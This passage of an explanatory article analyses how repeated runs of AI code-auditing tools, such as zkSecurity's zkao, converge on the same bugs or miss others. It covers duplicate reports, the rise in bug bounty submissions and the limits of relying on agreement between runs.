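| Chance of finding the bug in one run | After 5 runs | After 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Over 99.9% | Practically certain |
| 8%, as in Heelan's experiment | 34% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

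Five runs would find almost all the bugs in the first row but miss a bug like Heelan's about two times in three, even though the results would seem to have converged. Stopping after a few runs is therefore a mistake if a codebase contains many bugs like Heelan's. If most of its bugs are in the first or last row, the July advice is right, and spending more money on the same scan is largely a waste.

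To settle the matter, the firm would have to publish how many of a fairly large number of runs found each bug. It said in July that it was studying how many runs are enough.

Changes between runs could also reconcile the two answers. The February post lists better models and new bug patterns, as well as repetition, as sources of improvement, while the July claim applies only when the setup stays the same. In the aid-distribution audit, for example, the program let anyone replace its code, a flaw that zkSecurity calls obvious at first glance. zkao and ordinary chatbots missed it, but people found it. After the firm added the pattern to zkao's instructions, scans found it consistently. Before that, the flaw was probably in the bottom row of the table, where another fifty runs would have made little difference.

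CIRCL fits this explanation reasonably well, since the HPKE bug was found with a second model and the CP-ABE bug with a different harness. Anthropic's separate scan then found a serious flaw that was not among the seven. However, zkSecurity has not said how many times it ran each setup, so it is unclear whether more runs with Opus would have found the others.

### Why duplicate reports are common

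Convergence would also explain why different people report the same bugs. If a model finds a bug in 80% of runs, two researchers who each run it once will both find that bug 64% of the time. For a bug it finds in 8% of runs, they will both find it less than 1% of the time. The duplicates should therefore be mostly bugs that the model finds easily.

zkSecurity suspects that this happened at Bron Labs, which resolved several of the firm's findings in a single update called "Robustness fixes". The firm's guess is that Bron had run a model of its own and obtained an overlapping list. A human review could have produced the same update, so this is only suggestive. OpenSSL provides a firmer case. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, reports that AISLE and Anthropic independently found one of the seven flaws that OpenSSL announced in April 2026.

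Bug bounty platforms have seen the effect on a larger scale. Several of them date the surge in reports to February, when Opus 4.6 and other more capable models came out (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). Anyone with a subscription could then use the model that found five of CIRCL's bugs. The platform HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. Immunefi, another platform, now has a tool that warns researchers before they submit a duplicate report.

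More people are looking for bugs, which would have produced more duplicate reports even without convergence. Ng's figures are totals that don't show how many reports were duplicates, so they aren't enough to separate the two causes.

### Bugs that zkSecurity's tools missed

Agreement between runs can also create false confidence, because a model that consistently finds the same ten bugs may consistently miss others. In September, just after a list of the CIRCL, OpenVM and bron-crypto audits "and many others", Chaliasos admitted that the firm's AI auditors had missed some bugs. He did not say how serious they were.

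Chaliasos considers the bugs the tools missed irrelevant to both attackers and defenders, because the tools still found real bugs quickly. This is true for attackers, who need only one bug. It is harder to accept for defenders because, as Chaliasos writes elsewhere in the same article, a project can fix 99% of its bugs and still be exploited through the one that remains.
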